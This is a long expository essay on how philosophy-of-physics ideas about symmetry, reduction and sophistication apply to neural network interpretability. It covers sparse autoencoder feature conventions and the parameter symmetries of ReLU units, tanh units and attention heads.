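Dewar's theory of this world has two laws, that every glove is left-handed or right-handed and that no glove is both. Exchanging the words "left" and "right" turns each law into an equivalent one, so the exchange is a symmetry. In one model with three gloves, a is left-handed and b and c are right-handed. The exchange turns this into a model where a is right-handed and b and c are left-handed. The two models are not isomorphic in the usual sense, since the first has one left-handed glove and the second has two. But both satisfy the laws, and this world has no hands on which to try the gloves.

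We could adopt the convention that glove a is "left-handed", which keeps the first model and discards the second. This rule is simple, but it singles out glove a when nothing in the world justifies doing so, and "b is right-handed" now means only that b differs from a in handedness.

Reduction drops both words and keeps a single relation, "has the same hand as". In the example, b and c have the same hand and a differs from both, whichever model we started from. Dewar's reduced theory needs four laws. The first three make the relation reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The fourth is that if x differs in hand from y, and y from z, then x and z have the same hand, which limits the world to two hands.

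Sophistication keeps the words and the original laws but changes what counts as a model. A model now consists of some gloves, two unnamed hands, and an assignment of gloves to hands. Two models are isomorphic if we can match gloves with gloves and hands with hands so that the assignments agree. Models that differ only by exchanging left and right are therefore isomorphic, because we can match the left hand of one with the right hand of the other. The sentence "a is left-handed" has no truth value until someone decides which hand to call left, but "b and c have the same hand" is true on either choice. Every world still has two distinct hands, but there is no fact about which hand in one world is the same as a given hand in another.

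Dewar calls this internal sophistication because it builds a new kind of model. External sophistication is quicker because it keeps the old models and declares that the exchange counts as an isomorphism.

A symmetry alone does not oblige us to remove structure. Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, point out that the original theory can express whether a glove is left-handed or right-handed, while the reduced one cannot. We may want to express this if the theory is part of a wider language in which "left" already has a meaning, or if we think, in the spirit of Kant, that a glove alone in the universe would still be left-handed or right-handed.

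### When a reduction succeeds, and what it loses

A reduction starts from a complete set of invariants. Dewar then sets two requirements, which he calls the Goldilocks conditions because together they make the class of models neither too big nor too small:

- every model of the reduced theory must come from some model of the original theory;
- the invariants of every model of the original theory must form a model of the reduced theory.

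The glove example shows how each can fail. Without the fourth law, the reduced theory would allow three gloves that all differ from one another, which no assignment of left and right can produce. Adding a law that both hands must occur would exclude a world with only left-handed gloves, which the original theory allows.

The electric potential shows why reduction can require an extra law. The potential's law relates its rate of change, the electric field, to the charges. Rewriting this law in terms of the field removes the potential, but the law alone no longer guarantees that the total work done in carrying a charge around a closed loop is zero. The potential guaranteed this because it returns to its starting value around any loop. A theory of the field alone has to add this as a separate law, or it will allow fields that don't come from any potential.

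According to Dewar, the reduced theory explains less because it needs this addition. In the original theory, the work around a loop is zero because the field is the rate of change of something, whereas in the reduced theory this is a brute fact. Similarly, if "same hand" means that both gloves are left-handed or both are right-handed, it is trivial that b has the same hand as c whenever c has the same hand as b, but the reduced theory of gloves has to posit this. Dewar accepts that people will differ over how much such explanations matter.

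A sophisticated version of electrostatics avoids the loss. Its potential takes values on a line that has distances and a direction but no marked zero. Rates of change are defined on such a line, so the field is still the rate of change of a potential, and adding 100 volts everywhere turns a model into an isomorphic one.

Reduction may not be possible in a usable form for electromagnetism on regions with holes. The phase factors of loops are a complete set of invariants there, but Dewar regards it as an open question whether anyone can write equations for them that satisfy both conditions.

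### Length one and other units

For features, most researchers choose a convention. The usual one gives every direction length one, and it does more than tidy up the numbers. We can write any contribution as

aᵢdᵢ = (aᵢ‖dᵢ‖) × (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖),

where the second factor has length one. The coefficient under the convention is therefore aᵢ‖dᵢ‖. If we rescale the feature by s before applying the convention, this number becomes (aᵢ/s) × |s|‖dᵢ‖, which is the same for positive s and has the opposite sign for negative s. On input A, the feature along (3,4) has coefficient 2 with a direction of length 5, or coefficient 10 with a direction of length 1, and the product is 10 both times. A unit-length coefficient thus equals an invariant up to sign. Its size is the length of the contribution.

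*Making Symmetry Explicit* (Gomes 2026) describes the general pattern in physics. Fixing a gauge means choosing one description from each orbit by some condition. Every other description in the orbit can then be transformed into the chosen one. If we make this transformation before reading off a quantity, we get the same result whichever description we started from. Physicists call such quantities "dressed". They are invariant even though we used a convention to obtain them, and together they form a complete set. For the feature along (3,4), dressing means shrinking the direction to length one and enlarging the coefficient to match.

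Other conditions produce other dressed quantities. ICA, for example, usually fixes the standard deviation of the coefficients. We could also set each feature's largest absolute coefficient to one. Gomes regards each set of dressed quantities as equally complete and holds that the choice among them "is not a discovery about which are 'really' fundamental".

| Convention | Feature along (3,4) on A, B, C | Feature along (1,0) on A, B, C | Ratio of sizes on C |
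|---|---|---|---|
| Direction has length one | 10, 0, 5 | 0, 5, −1 | 5 |
| Coefficients have standard deviation one | 2.45, 0, 1.22 | 0, 1.90, −0.38 | 3.2 |
| Largest absolute coefficient is one | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, −0.2 | 2.5 |

Every number in the table is invariant up to sign, but the rows give different ratios of the first feature's strength to the second's on input C. The top row measures how far a feature moves the activation vector, the middle row compares this distance with the feature's usual variation, and the bottom row compares it with the feature's maximum. A researcher's claim that one feature is five times as strong as another can therefore be invariant and still depend on which of these measures she used. The top row also requires a measure of length in activation space, which the equation x = Da does not supply.

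### Choosing a sign

Unit length leaves two directions on each line, and any rule for choosing between them has to jump somewhere. Suppose a rule picks (1,0) for the horizontal line, and we turn the line gradually through half a circle. If the choice never jumps, it turns with the line and ends at (−1,0). But the line is back where it started, so the rule must also pick (1,0), which is a contradiction.

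Because of this jump, two training runs that find almost the same line can end up with almost opposite directions. If the convention makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, (0.71, −0.70) keeps its sign but (0.70, −0.71) becomes (−0.70, 0.71). Sorting features by frequency has the same defect when two are almost equally common, because a few extra sentences in the data can swap their positions. The magnetic monopole, discussed earlier, is a more elaborate case, in which no single potential covers the whole sphere. Gomes notes that a gauge condition generally works only for part of the space of possible fields.

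Most sparse autoencoders fix the sign differently, by forbidding negative coefficients. This works well if a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. Exactly one of the two directions on its line then gives non-negative coefficients, and a small rotation of the line doesn't flip the choice.

### Opposed concepts

The feature along (1,0) has coefficients of opposite signs on inputs B and C. A gauge condition should select a description from each orbit, but no description in this feature's orbit has only nonnegative coefficients. An autoencoder that forbids negative coefficients therefore has to use a description outside the orbit, in which (−1,0) is a separate feature.

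Suppose the line represents temperature, with hot things on one side and cold things on the other. A dictionary with signed coefficients has one feature for it, "temperature", while a dictionary with non-negative coefficients has two, "hot" and "cold". The activation vectors are the same in both cases, and so is the number of active features on each input, because no input activates both "hot" and "cold". But the total number of features in the example rises from two to three. Changing the order, sign or scale of features can't change how many there are, so forbidding negative coefficients amounts to an assumption about what a feature is.

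We cannot test this assumption with the activation vectors, because both kinds of description can represent the same vectors. We can rewrite any signed dictionary as a non-negative one by adding the opposite of each direction that has negative coefficients. A non-negative dictionary is already a signed one whose coefficients are never negative. The two descriptions differ in how many entries the dictionary needs and how we interpret those entries.

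The theorem about sparse coefficients fits the signed count better. A direction and its opposite add up to zero, so a dictionary that contains both has a spark of only 2, which is too low for the theorem to apply at any limit k on the number of active features. With k = 2, for instance, the vector (5,0) can be written as 5 × (1,0) or as 6 × (1,0) + 1 × (−1,0), and neither code has a negative coefficient. Replacing the pair with one signed feature removes this obstacle.

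Allowing signs also has practical advantages. AbsTopK, the signed variant that Nelson and colleagues adopt, can represent both ends of a temperature scale with a single dictionary entry. Many trained dictionaries contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which suggests that non-negative autoencoders split such scales across two entries.

However, the two ends of a line may represent unrelated concepts. When a network represents more features than its activation vectors have entries, it can't make all the feature directions perpendicular. It might put "muddy footprint" and "tax return" at opposite ends of a line because they rarely occur in the same text. A signed autoencoder would then report one feature where a reader would recognise two. Chen and colleagues forbid negative coefficients for a similar reason. Researchers can only tell whether a particular line carries one concept or two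 by reading the inputs at both ends, so a design that treats every line in the dictionary the same way will probably be wrong for some of them.

### An imposed order

Only the order of the features is still free. We can fix it after training by sorting them, for example by how often they are active. Wang and colleagues instead build the order into training. They start from Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct activation vectors from a small first group of features, and then from a few larger groups that contain it. General features such as "punctuation mark" tend to end up in the early groups and specific ones such as "comma" in later groups, but the order within a group remains free.

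The ordered autoencoder treats every position as the end of a group. Its loss is a weighted average of the errors that remain when the decoder uses only the first feature, only the first two, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A feature in fifth place can reduce the error at every cut-off from five onwards, while a feature in last place helps only with the whole dictionary. The loss therefore tends to be lower when the most useful features come first.

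Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that this removes all the remaining ambiguity. They assume the spark condition, unit-length directions, non-negative coefficients, and true features listed from most to least frequent. They argue that any dictionary with the lowest possible loss reconstructs the data perfectly, so the spark condition makes it the true dictionary up to order, sign and scale. Unit length then fixes the scale, non-negativity fixes the sign, and the frequencies fix the order.

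The last step is not sound as it stands, because the loss does not sort features by frequency. Suppose the feature along (1,0) has coefficient 1 on three inputs, and the feature along (0,1) has coefficient 10 on a fourth. If the frequent feature comes first, the squared error at the first cut-off is 100. If the rare one comes first, the error is 3. The error at the second cut-off is zero in both cases, so the lowest loss puts the rare feature first, contrary to the theorem. The loss is lower when features that remove more error come first, and the error a feature removes is roughly the total squared length of its contributions. In the artificial data that Wang and colleagues use, the non-zero coefficients of all features follow the same distribution, so the frequent features also remove the most error and the problem does not appear.

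Their experiments measure agreement in order with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the first experiment, 100 known features generated 100,000 data points in 80 dimensions, with five features active at a time and some features much more common than others. Over ten training runs, the correlation with the true order averaged 0.73 for ordered autoencoders, 0.12 or less for Matryoshka autoencoders, and 0.02 for ordinary ones. The ordered autoencoders also recovered the directions better, with an average cosine of 0.81 compared with about 0.5 for the rest. In another artificial test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, the ordered autoencoders recovered the directions about as well as the others and reconstructed the data less accurately. They still showed a correlation of about 0.5 with the true order when all features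 were about equally common.

A language model's features have no known true order, so for Gemma 2 2B the team compared separately trained autoencoders with each other, using nine runs of each design. The feature order in the ordered autoencoders agreed well from run to run, with a correlation of almost 0.8. However, their feature directions, averaged over the whole dictionary of 4,096, agreed less between runs than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, although the features near the front agreed more. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, this early advantage over Matryoshka autoencoders with randomly chosen groups ended after about 128 features.

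Two ordered autoencoders for Pythia-70M started training with the same random numbers but used different text datasets, and their feature orders agreed almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features near the end of the list hardly move from their starting values. If so, much of the agreement comes from the shared starting point rather than from the language model.

Sorting the features of a finished dictionary is purely a convention, because it doesn't change any feature's contribution, but imposing an order during training can change which dictionary the autoencoder learns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen order could suppress other equally valid dictionaries. Their ordered autoencoders also reconstructed Gemma's activation vectors slightly less well.

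### Keeping only the contributions

A reduction of the linear feature model keeps the rank-one terms and discards directions and coefficients. As we have seen, these terms form a complete set of invariants, so the reduced theory can describe the activation vectors X as the sum of an unordered collection of n rank-one matrices.

The law that a matrix has rank one needs a statement that mentions no direction. Pick any two rows and any two columns of the matrix. The four entries where they cross must satisfy

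top left × bottom right = top right × bottom left.

The feature along (3,4) contributes (6,8) on input A and (3,4) on input C, and these satisfy 6 × 4 = 3 × 8. Sparsity also carries over, because it only requires that at most k of the matrices have a non-zero column for each input.

Both Goldilocks conditions hold if we leave out dead features. Any non-zero matrix that obeys the law comes from a direction and a list of coefficients, because we can take one of its non-zero columns as the direction and every other column is a multiple of it. Conversely, any direction and coefficients produce a matrix that obeys the law, because both products multiply the same two entries of the direction and the same two coefficients.

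This took a paragraph, whereas the corresponding task for loops in electromagnetism is still open. One reason is that the residual group treats each feature separately, so a single multiplication cancels the arbitrary number. Another is that any nontrivial change of order, sign or scale alters the dictionary, as long as no two directions lie on the same line. In electromagnetism, by contrast, constant phase rotations leave every potential unchanged, and a theory that ignores them loses information about how neighbouring regions fit together.

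Two teams that know feature contributions on different inputs can combine their results without agreeing on any units. Suppose one team knows only the contributions on input A and the other only those on B and C. The first team has (6,8). The second has (5,0) on B, and (3,4) and (−1,0) on C. Since (6,8) and (3,4) lie on one line, they belong to the same feature, and (5,0) and (−1,0) belong to the other. Around the Aharonov–Bohm coil, by contrast, the invariants of the two halves of the ring do not determine the flux.

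Wang and colleagues use a reduced quantity to measure how well an autoencoder recovers known features. For each true feature, they take the inputs on which it is active and average the squared distance between its true and estimated contributions. They divide this by the average squared length of the true contributions, then average over all features. An autoencoder that returned every contribution at half its true length would score 0.25, whatever units it used. In their artificial data, this measure tracked the recovery of the true directions better than the ordinary reconstruction error did, because rare features barely affect that error.

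The reduction loses an explanation, in the way Dewar describes. In the original model, all of a feature's contributions lie on one line because each is a multiple of the same direction. The reduced theory has to state this as a law about matrices. The reduction also takes more storage. With activation vectors of 2,000 entries and a million inputs, one feature takes two billion numbers as a matrix but only 1,002,000 as a direction and a list of coefficients. To save the space, we would have to split the matrix again, and so choose a unit.

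The reduced theory also loses the direction of any feature that is inactive on every input in a collection. Steering needs a direction even where the feature is absent, so under this theory a researcher could not steer the network on these inputs with a direction learned from other texts.

### An unordered dictionary of lines

The sophisticated version keeps the part of that direction that is not conventional. A feature now consists of a line through the origin of activation space and, for each input, a point on that line, which is the feature's contribution. The dictionary is an unordered set of these features. A feature has a coefficient only once we choose a non-zero point on its line as the unit. If we choose (3,4), the feature's coefficient on input A is 2, and if we choose (0.6,0.8), it is 10.

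This resembles Dewar's version of electrostatics. There, the potential takes values on a line that has distances but no zero, whereas a feature's line has a zero but no unit or positive direction. If we forbid negative coefficients, the feature's line becomes a half-line starting at zero, and only the unit is left unspecified.

"The coefficient on A is 2" has no truth value until someone chooses a unit, just as "a is left-handed" has none until someone decides which hand to call left. Sophistication restores the explanation that reduction gave up, which is that a feature's contributions lie on one line because the feature has only one line.

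Researchers can also get the same effect externally, by storing D and a as ordinary lists of numbers and agreeing to treat lists that differ only in order, sign or scale as the same dictionary. Anyone who calls a dictionary unique "up to permutation and scaling" already does this.

Gomes argues that such an attitude is enough if the symmetries preserve everything that the formulation holds fixed and the task involves only one model at a time. He gives the example of a globe, which shows the same geography however we turn it. But to compare today's continents with those of Pangaea, the ancient supercontinent, we have to decide how to line up the two globes, and we can't work that out just from knowing that rotations don't matter.

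We can likewise ignore the order, sign and scale of features when we compute an activation vector or ablate a feature, because any choice of them gives the same answer. Scale does matter when TopK selects which features to keep. To compare two dictionaries, we also need a rule for matching their features. Wang and colleagues use the one-to-one matching that gives the highest average cosine between directions, though in some tests they match features by the correlation between their coefficients instead. These rules agree when two dictionaries differ only by order and positive rescaling, but need not otherwise.

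### Does the distinction matter?

Martens and Read call sophistication underdeveloped in *Sophistry about symmetries?* (2020). They deny Dewar's claim that a sophisticated theory always keeps the explanatory virtues of the original, and they connect this dispute with the one between the interpretational and motivational views of symmetries. External sophistication does not supply the account of common content that the motivational view requires, because one declares the models isomorphic without first saying what structure they share. Bradley and Weatherall sum up the complaint as "theft over honest toil".

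The complaint has little force against features, because it is easy to identify what their equivalent descriptions have in common. Rescaled descriptions share the line and the points on it, and reordered descriptions share the set. Someone who declares relabelled dictionaries equivalent can therefore say what they share. The complaint would be more serious for a larger group of transformations if nobody had identified what the descriptions it relates have in common.

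Bradley and Weatherall object more radically that Dewar's distinction between reduction and internal sophistication, though clear for the gloves, is not clear for electromagnetism. For the gloves, reduction means writing new laws in new words, and internal sophistication means keeping the old laws but interpreting them through new models. Physicists, however, present electromagnetism by defining a kind of mathematical object and stating which transformations preserve it, not by listing sentences in formal logic. Both the formulation with only the field strength, which Dewar counts as reduced, and the formulation with a connection on phase circles, which he counts as sophisticated, came about in this way. Bradley and Weatherall suggest that if either should be called "reduced", it is the connection formulation, since it has less structure.

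They also argue that reduced theories can't be identified by a lack of symmetries, because even the reduced theory of gloves has a symmetry. We can exchange x and y in "x has the same hand as y" without affecting the laws. They conclude that the choice between formulations depends on what we want to do with them. For example, a formulation with more distinguishable quantities may better represent how the parts of a system fit together, even if those quantities vary under a symmetry.

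Bradley and Weatherall address the distinction as Dewar draws it. They note that others, including Gomes, Read and the philosopher Eleanor March, have recently used "internal sophistication" in other senses, which they do not examine in depth. March and colleagues, for instance, sorted half a dozen formulations of teleparallel gravity into reduced and sophisticated ones. Bradley and Weatherall doubt that any sharper definition would capture anything important for physics.

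Dewar holds that the reduced and sophisticated versions of a theory agree about what there is and differ only in what they explain. He thinks that whether this makes them different theories depends on whether explanations reflect something in the world or are merely helpful to us.

Neural network features support much of Bradley and Weatherall's scepticism. If every feature is active on some input, we can recover the lines from the rank-one terms and the terms from the lines with their points, so the reduced and sophisticated versions contain the same information. They differ only for features that are inactive on every input at hand. The sophisticated version keeps the lines of these features, and the reduced version drops them. Whether to keep these lines is a practical decision. A researcher who wants to summarise the network's behaviour on a fixed set of texts loses nothing by dropping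 them, but one who plans to steer the network on new texts needs them.

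## Symmetries of the network's weights

So far we have kept the network fixed. Changing the order, sign or scale of its features altered the directions and coefficients, but not the activation vector x that they add up to. We can also change the network's weights in certain ways without changing its output on any input. Researchers call such a change a parameter symmetry, and it usually changes x.

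### Redescribing a vector and changing the network

Recent papers use "gauge freedom" for both kinds of change, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the two entries of the activation vectors in our example are the outputs of two ReLU units, and the next layer computes the score x₁ + 2x₂. The scores are 22 for input A, 5 for B and 10 for C. We now divide the second unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weight by ten.

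| Input | Old activation vector | Old score, x₁ + 2x₂ | New activation vector | New score, x₁ + 20x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6,8) | 22 | (6,0.8) | 22 |
| B | (5,0) | 5 | (5,0) | 5 |
| C | (2,4) | 10 | (2,0.4) | 10 |

Let M be the matrix by which a weight change multiplies the activation vectors. Here it is diagonal, with entries 1 and 1/10. Since x = Da, the new vectors are Mx = (MD)a. If we relabel the features at the same time,

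D becomes MDPS and a becomes S⁻¹P⁻¹a.

The residual group multiplies the dictionary on the right without changing x, whereas the weight change multiplies the dictionary on the left and changes x but not the coefficients.

The contributions are unaffected by relabelling but therefore depend on the choice of weights. On input C, the contribution of the feature along (3,4) was (3,4) and is now (3,0.4). Its length falls from 5 to about 3, while the other feature's contribution keeps its length of 1. A researcher could correctly report that the first feature is five times as strong as the other, and a colleague whose network computes exactly the same function could correctly report a factor of about three. Neither relabelling nor the weight change affects the ratio of a feature's coefficients on two inputs, or the product of gradient and contribution. The gradient is now (1,20), so the product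 is still 3 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 11.

M affects the two main methods for finding features differently. ICA should find the same features with transformed directions, because M does not affect the coefficients or their independence. Training a sparse autoencoder on the new vectors may produce a different dictionary, because training reduces the distances between activation vectors and their reconstructions, and M changes those distances.

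### ReLU and tanh units

A hidden unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v adds vσ(w·u + b) to the next layer's input, where u is the unit's input and σ is its activation function. Because these terms are summed, reordering the units does not change the network's output as long as each unit keeps its own weights and bias.

The other symmetries depend on σ. For ReLU and any positive s,

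max(0, sz) = s max(0, z),

so we can multiply w and b by s and divide v by s. A negative s does not work: max(0, 3) is 3, but max(0, −3) is 0. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, behaves the other way round. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the signs of w, b and v together. But tanh(2) is 0.96, while twice tanh(1) is 1.52, so we cannot rescale.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects symmetries of this kind. If there is no activation function between two layers, the first can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the network's output. Activation functions that only rescale the whole vector, by a factor that depends on its length, allow rotations and reflections. ReLU and tanh act on each unit separately, so they allow much smaller groups of transformations.

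The same groups appear in feature dictionaries. A layer of three tanh units has 6 orders and 8 choices of sign, or 48 equivalent versions, as many as three signed features with unit-length directions. ReLU units can be reordered and rescaled by positive factors, and so can the features of a non-negative dictionary. The ReLU case matches because the features of a standard sparse autoencoder are its hidden ReLU units. Relabelling these units is a parameter symmetry of the autoencoder, but it doesn't change the network whose activations the autoencoder describes.

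Reordering and rescaling do not exhaust the symmetries of deeper ReLU networks. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, start from the fact that every layer after the first receives only non-negative numbers. Suppose a layer receives one such number u and computes

max(0, u − 1) + max(0, u).

The second unit is linear here, because u is never negative. We can therefore turn the first unit round and let the second compensate:

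max(0, 1 − u) + 2 max(0, u) − 1.

Both formulas give 0.5 for u = 0.5 and 5 for u = 3. But the first unit is active when u is above 1 in the original network and when u is below 1 in the new one. Anyone who read this unit as a feature would describe it in opposite ways in the two networks.

For a network with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries for typical weights. Networks with two hidden layers can have others. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers has only these two kinds of symmetry, but the whole network has more. We therefore can't always find all of a network's symmetries by checking it layer by layer.

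### Attention heads

Transformers have a much larger continuous symmetry group. An attention head moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices map each token's activation vector to three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first token receives. A fourth matrix maps the result back to the length of the activation vector.

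An attention head uses queries and keys only through their dot products. For example, the dot product of the query (1,2) and the key (3,1) is 5. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, it becomes 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1, which is still 5. More generally, we can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix G without changing the dot products if we multiply all keys by the transpose of G's inverse. Similarly, we can multiply the values by any invertible matrix and undo this in the output matrix.

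Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that standard attention has no other symmetries apart from reordering the heads. Its group is

((GL(d_k))^h × (GL(d_v))^h) ⋊ S_h,

where h is the number of heads, d_k is the length of queries and keys, d_v is the length of values, GL(d) is the group of invertible d × d matrices, and S_h is the group of reorderings of the heads. The sign ⋊ indicates that reordering the heads also reorders the matrices that belong to them.

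The theorem requires that the weight matrices have full column rank, so that they lose no dimension unnecessarily, and that the inputs allow enough control over the heads' attention. The group is smaller for models such as LLaMA and Qwen, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. G must then commute with these rotations, which typically leaves one non-zero complex number to choose for each pair of entries. For queries of length 64, G has 64 free real parameters instead of 4,096.

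Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million weights. This matches the figure we get if we assume 12 layers of 12 heads with queries and values of length 64, since 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648. About one per cent of the weight space's dimensions are therefore redundant in this way. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision and other transformations produced large errors.

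The formula covers only the attention part of a transformer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) combines the same attention symmetries with reorderings of the ReLU units between attention layers, and notes that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, adds scalings and sign flips.

These matrices cancel inside each head, so they do not change the activation vectors that pass from layer to layer, or the features of those vectors. They would affect only a decomposition of the queries, keys or values themselves.

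*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook, argues that if equivalent networks can differ by a rotation of a layer's activity, it may be luck that one particular unit represents someone's grandmother. This worry is justified for the entries of a query or key, but weaker for ReLU and tanh units, which do not have this rotational freedom.

### An invertible map before a linear readout

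The same freedom appears wherever a vector goes straight into a linear step. Jericho Cain tested its consequences in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. If the last layer computes y = Wh from a hidden vector h, then for any invertible M

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh.

In our example, we could replace each vector (x₁, x₂) by (y₁, y₂) = (x₁ − x₂, x₂) and the score x₁ + 2x₂ by y₁ + 3y₂. A becomes (−2, 8) and B stays (5, 0). Their scores are still 22 and 5, but the cosine between them changes from 0.6 to −0.24.

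Cain trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from the Digits dataset and a small convolutional network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10. He then applied an invertible map before the last layer of each and adjusted that layer's weights to undo it. No prediction changed, and no score changed by more than about 0.00001. But the cosine similarity between the representations of pairs of inputs changed by 0.133 on average for Digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

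Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. He reports that roughly 28 per cent of the neighbours changed on Digits, but this overstates the effect. He divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in either list, and gets 0.72. If eight of ten neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain twelve different inputs, so this measure is 8/12, or 0.67, although only 20 per cent of the neighbours were replaced. A value of 0.72 means that about 16 per cent were replaced if all inputs behave alike, and at most 28 per cent in any case. The CIFAR-10 result is almost identical.

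The distortion depends on how unevenly M stretches the space. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged. When M stretched one direction twenty times as much as another, the average change in cosine on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.08, and 37 per cent of inputs got a new nearest neighbour.

These results show that cosine similarity is not a property of the function a network computes, but they do not show that a given network's cosines are arbitrary. The freedom exists only if everything that takes h as input is linear and we can adjust all of it. It also matters how the network produces h. If h comes from ReLU units, no choice of their weights can give the entry −2, so the map in our example would have to be an extra layer. With the architecture held fixed, only the smaller group of reorderings and positive rescalings remains, apart from special cases like the linear unit in the previous example. Cain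 expects that normalisation and skip connections in transformers may restrict the choice further.

François and Ravera (2026) state in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* that layer normalisation, added constants and activation functions that act on each entry separately prevent arbitrary changes of basis in the vectors passed between layers. This restriction is separate from the symmetries inside attention heads.

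### Similar functions, dissimilar activity

Even the small symmetry group for ReLU units can change a layer's geometry considerably. Neuroscientists often describe a population of neurons by how similarly it responds to different stimuli, and use these similarities to compare brains with artificial networks. A representational similarity matrix lists the dot products of the activation vectors for each pair of inputs. In our example, these products are 30 for A and B, 44 for A and C, and 10 for B and C. Rescaling the second unit changes the product for A and C to 12.32 and leaves the other two unchanged. The correlation between the original and rescaled products is only 0.21, although the two networks compute the same function.

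*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyses such changes for networks with one hidden layer. The parameter symmetries it considers affect hidden activity through three basic operations and their inverses: adding a unit whose effects cancel, for instance one with outgoing weights of zero; duplicating a unit and dividing its outgoing weights between the copies; and rescaling a unit. Each operation changes the similarity matrix, because every unit adds its own rank-one term to it.

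A wider network can have more units beyond those needed to compute its function, so its similarity matrix can vary more. For ReLU, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference, such as a brain recording, grows with the number of units until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. For ten inputs with at least nine entries each, adding 44 units to the smallest network that computes the function is typically enough to allow correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1.

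The function a network computes does not determine its geometry on its own, but together with a preference for small weights it can. Consider all networks of a given width that compute the same function and are related by these symmetries. Under certain further conditions, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same similarity matrix, in which each unit counts in proportion to the size of its effect on the output. Many training methods include a penalty on squared weights, though this does not guarantee that training ends at the minimum. The analysis does not cover deeper networks and may not include every symmetry.

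### Fixing or removing the redundancy

As with features, one can choose a convention for the weights or keep only invariant quantities. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the vectors to have equal spread in every direction and is also the first step of ICA. After whitening, two versions of h related by an invertible map differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves cosines unchanged. But whitening also helps determine which vectors count as similar. On Digits, the variances along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening gives a direction in which the vectors hardly vary as much weight as one in which their standard deviation is about 49 times larger.

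*Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) fixes the scale of ReLU units instead. If a unit's incoming weights have length n₁ and its outgoing weights have length n₂, rescaling leaves the product n₁n₂ unchanged but can set the ratio n₁/n₂ to any positive value. Terin adds a training penalty that pushes this ratio towards one. For example, if the lengths are 4 and 1, halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both lengths 2. This also gives the smallest sum of squares, 8 instead of 17, so it agrees with the selection rule of Theiss and colleagues.

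Terin trained a network with 20 hidden units to fit a curve from noisy points. At the highest learning rate he tried, ordinary training became unstable and training with the penalty remained stable, but the penalised network had the larger error, 0.568 compared with 0.521. At a lower learning rate, a weak penalty made no clear difference to the error and a strong one increased it. Redundant scales can therefore affect how training proceeds, even though they do not change the function.

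He calls the structure mathematically equivalent to gauge symmetry in field theory. But a unit's scale, like a feature's, is the same for all inputs. The resemblance is closer if we treat the units, rather than the inputs, as the points. We can choose each hidden unit's scale independently, and the weight connecting two units changes with both choices, much as the electromagnetic potential relates phases at neighbouring points. The product of the weights along a path from input to output stays the same, because the scales of the units in between cancel. But a weight may be zero or lose information, whereas the physical rule for comparing phases can always be reversed.

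An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and its output depends on its value and output matrices only through W_OW_V. François and Ravera propose a reduction that works with these products directly. The products are invariant but larger. With activation vectors of length 768 and queries of length 64, W_Q and W_K together contain 98,304 numbers, and their product contains 589,824. The product must also have rank at most 64, a constraint that holds automatically when it is computed from W_Q and W_K. François and Ravera report no experiments, and they deny that transformers have gauge symmetries in the sense of field theory.

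Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, replaces hidden activations with a "knowledge matrix". For a ReLU network, this matrix contains the gradient of each output score multiplied entry by entry by the input, plus a column for the combined effect of all added constants, so that each row sums to the score. At a typical input, any two networks that compute the same function near that input have the same matrix. However, Armenta reports that ordinary hidden activations were better for detecting images altered to deceive a network, with five of six detectors and against all sixteen types of attack, so a quantity that depends on more than the function can evidently be more useful.

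Armenta also disagrees with Cain about centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure for comparing networks. Cain treats it as an approximation to a gauge-invariant quantity. Armenta points out that its designers wanted it to be unaffected by rotations and uniform rescaling, but not by every invertible map. As with features, the choice of group depends on which differences we want to count.

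### Rovelli's ships

A label that makes no difference within one system may still matter when we connect that system to another. In *Why Gauge?*, Rovelli (2013) makes this objection to the idea that gauge is mere redundancy, and calls the quantities that vary under gauge transformations "handles" through which systems couple.

He illustrates this with two squadrons of spaceships. Suppose one squadron has ships at positions 2, 5 and 9 along a line, and the other has ships at 20 and 26. If only the distances within a squadron affect its behaviour, the positions are redundant. We could add 100 to all of them, and the gaps would still be 3 and 4 in the first squadron and 6 in the second. If a spring then connects the last ship of the first squadron to the first ship of the second, its force depends on 20 − 9 = 11, which we cannot calculate from 3, 4 and 6. This number is the difference between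 two positions that are each redundant within their own squadron.

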